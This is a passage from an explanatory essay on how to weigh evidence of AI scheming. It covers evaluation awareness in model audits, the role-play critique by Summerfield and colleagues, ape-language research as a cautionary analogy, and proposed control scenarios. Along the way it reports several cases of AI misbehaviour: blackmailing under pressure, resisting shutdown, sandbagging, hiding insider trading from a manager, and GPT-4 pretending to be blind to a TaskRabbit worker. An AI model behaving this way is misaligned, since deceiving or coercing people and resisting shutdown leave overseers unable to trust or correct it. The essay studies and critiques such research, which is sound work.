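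Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity for a similar purpose. These tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about how much the choices changed, or whether they became better or worse. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

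### Apes, actors and single acts

Summerfield and colleagues offer role-play as one of their main explanations for apparent scheming. They compare a model to an actor who can convincingly play a gangster, a performance that is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home. They also note that researchers often write scenarios that lead towards bad behaviour. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, for example, the researchers put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal.

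They draw a comparison with research on apes to show how such results can mislead. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe to use 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to make new meanings. But the researchers kept no proper account of how often meaningful combinations would arise by chance. Later, the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. In his longest "sentence", which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

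Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control for tests of AI models. Many scenarios give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task and to shut itself down. When the model wavers, the researchers report that it resists shutdown. A control scenario could create the same conflict over which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavered just as much over the desserts, its behaviour in the shutdown scenario would be little evidence of self-preservation.

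People tend to infer character from a single act even when they know the situation required it. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writers' real views. Even when students knew that the writers had been assigned a side, they judged those who wrote pro-Castro essays to be more favourable to Castro than those who wrote anti-Castro ones. An evaluator may make the same mistake about a model after writing a scenario that left it only one option.

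People can also go wrong when they generalise from an AI model's successes. In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people expect the models to succeed on questions they get wrong.

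### In defence of striking demonstrations

A single striking run can still prove that a behaviour is possible, give early warning of it and show researchers what to measure next. Summerfield and colleagues accept some of this, agreeing that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases and that early publication is sometimes justified when models improve every few months. Some of the work they criticise claims only that a behaviour is possible. In one study, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers called the case an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how often it would happen.

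Role-play is a weaker objection to a claim of this kind, because someone still receives the blackmail threat even if the model sent it only to fit the story. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to do so is less dangerous, because people can tell it what to do. That is true if the model understands its instructions as people meant them, but R1's confusion over an arithmetic test shows that we can't assume it will.

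Their example for early warning is a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. The player may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only further calls will show which. They also reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because its consequences could be catastrophic. They say that lowering the standard invites groupthink and damages the field's credibility. They are right about what researchers should report, but a company can still pause an assistant while it runs more trials.

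The strongest part of the defence may be that demonstrations lead to better experiments. The sandbagging scenario began as a striking result, and both sides of the dispute about o3 learned more by varying the scenario. Ape-language research followed a similar course. Terrace initially hoped that Nim would one day act as an interpreter in the African jungle, but the data he collected led to the field's collapse.

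Other researchers can test an AI demonstration much more easily than they could have raised another chimpanzee like Washoe, provided they have the full scenario. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model hiring a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretending to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Because the prompts and transcript are not public, outsiders cannot check how much of the deception originated with the model.
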